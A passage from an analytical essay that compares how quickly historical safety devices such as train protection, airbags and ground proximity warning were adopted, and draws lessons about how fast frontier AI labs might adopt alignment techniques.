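| Kavach | Unclear | Unfinished | High | Good | Low | Several | State programme | Some |
| Continuous brakes | 17 | A few | Moderate | Good by 1875 | High | Armagh | 1889 Act | Faster trains |
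| Ground proximity warning | About 5 | 1 to 2 | Low | Fair | None | TWA, 1974 | 1974 rule | Little |
| Airbags | 18 | 7 | A few hundred dollars per car | Disputed | None | No single one | 1991 law | Little at first |
| Human feedback at AI labs | 4 to 5 | About 1 | Very low | Good | None | None | None | Large |
| Alignment techniques against rare harms | Undecided | Probably months | Often low, sometimes unknown | Partial | None | Break-ins of 2026 | None | Often little |

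Nearly every case involved both accidents and mandates, so they don't distinguish fast adoption from slow. Both seem nearly necessary for the adoption of a device that customers don't notice. Human feedback is the only technique in the table that companies adopted fully without either, and it made the product much better.

Installation time depends mostly on how much equipment a company needs and whether that equipment already exists. Ground proximity warning, TPWS and Japan's train stop were nearly finished products when the decision came to install them, and all were in general use within four years. Congress required PTC before suppliers had built much of it. The Dutch case fits less well, because the railway had a single owner and a working design but still took 35 years.

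The time regulators took to decide is harder to explain. Ground proximity warning was cheap, and regulators required it within about five years. Airbags were not very expensive either, but requiring them took 18 years. The difference may be that airbags raised the price of every car while the industry disputed the evidence, or that no single disaster prompted regulators to act. We can't tell from this history which of these mattered, because airbags had all three disadvantages.

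Twelve cases can't prove much. If each of the six causes is either present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. The causes also affect one another, as when an accident leads to a mandate. Worse, these are mostly famous technologies that succeeded in the end. A device that companies quietly rejected, with no later disaster to make people ask about it, is unlikely to appear in any history.

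### What is different about frontier labs

Labs should be able to install a technique far faster than a railway could. They need no trackside equipment and no cooperation from other companies, and they replace their models within months. A railway that put ATP only in new trains, each lasting 35 years, would equip about 3% of its fleet a year. A lab that releases a model every six months and retires each one after a year could apply a technique to all its current models within about 18 months. The exception is a model whose weights the lab has published, since it can't recall the copies.

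The long installation times in the table are therefore a poor guide to AI, but the long waits for a decision could still apply. Airbags needed no trackside equipment either. Carmakers redesigned their cars every few years and could have added airbags each time, but for most of two decades they didn't.

It is less clear that having only a few labs helps. A regulator can more easily inspect nine companies than the dozens that ran British trains in 1889, and a handful of chief executives can meet in one room. But a few large companies also dominated the American car industry, which made it easier for them to resist together. When there are only a few labs, one that refuses to take part can hold a large share of the market.

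Short model lifetimes in one respect make it harder to decide whether to adopt a technique, because the lab may already be training the next model by the time researchers have good evidence about it.
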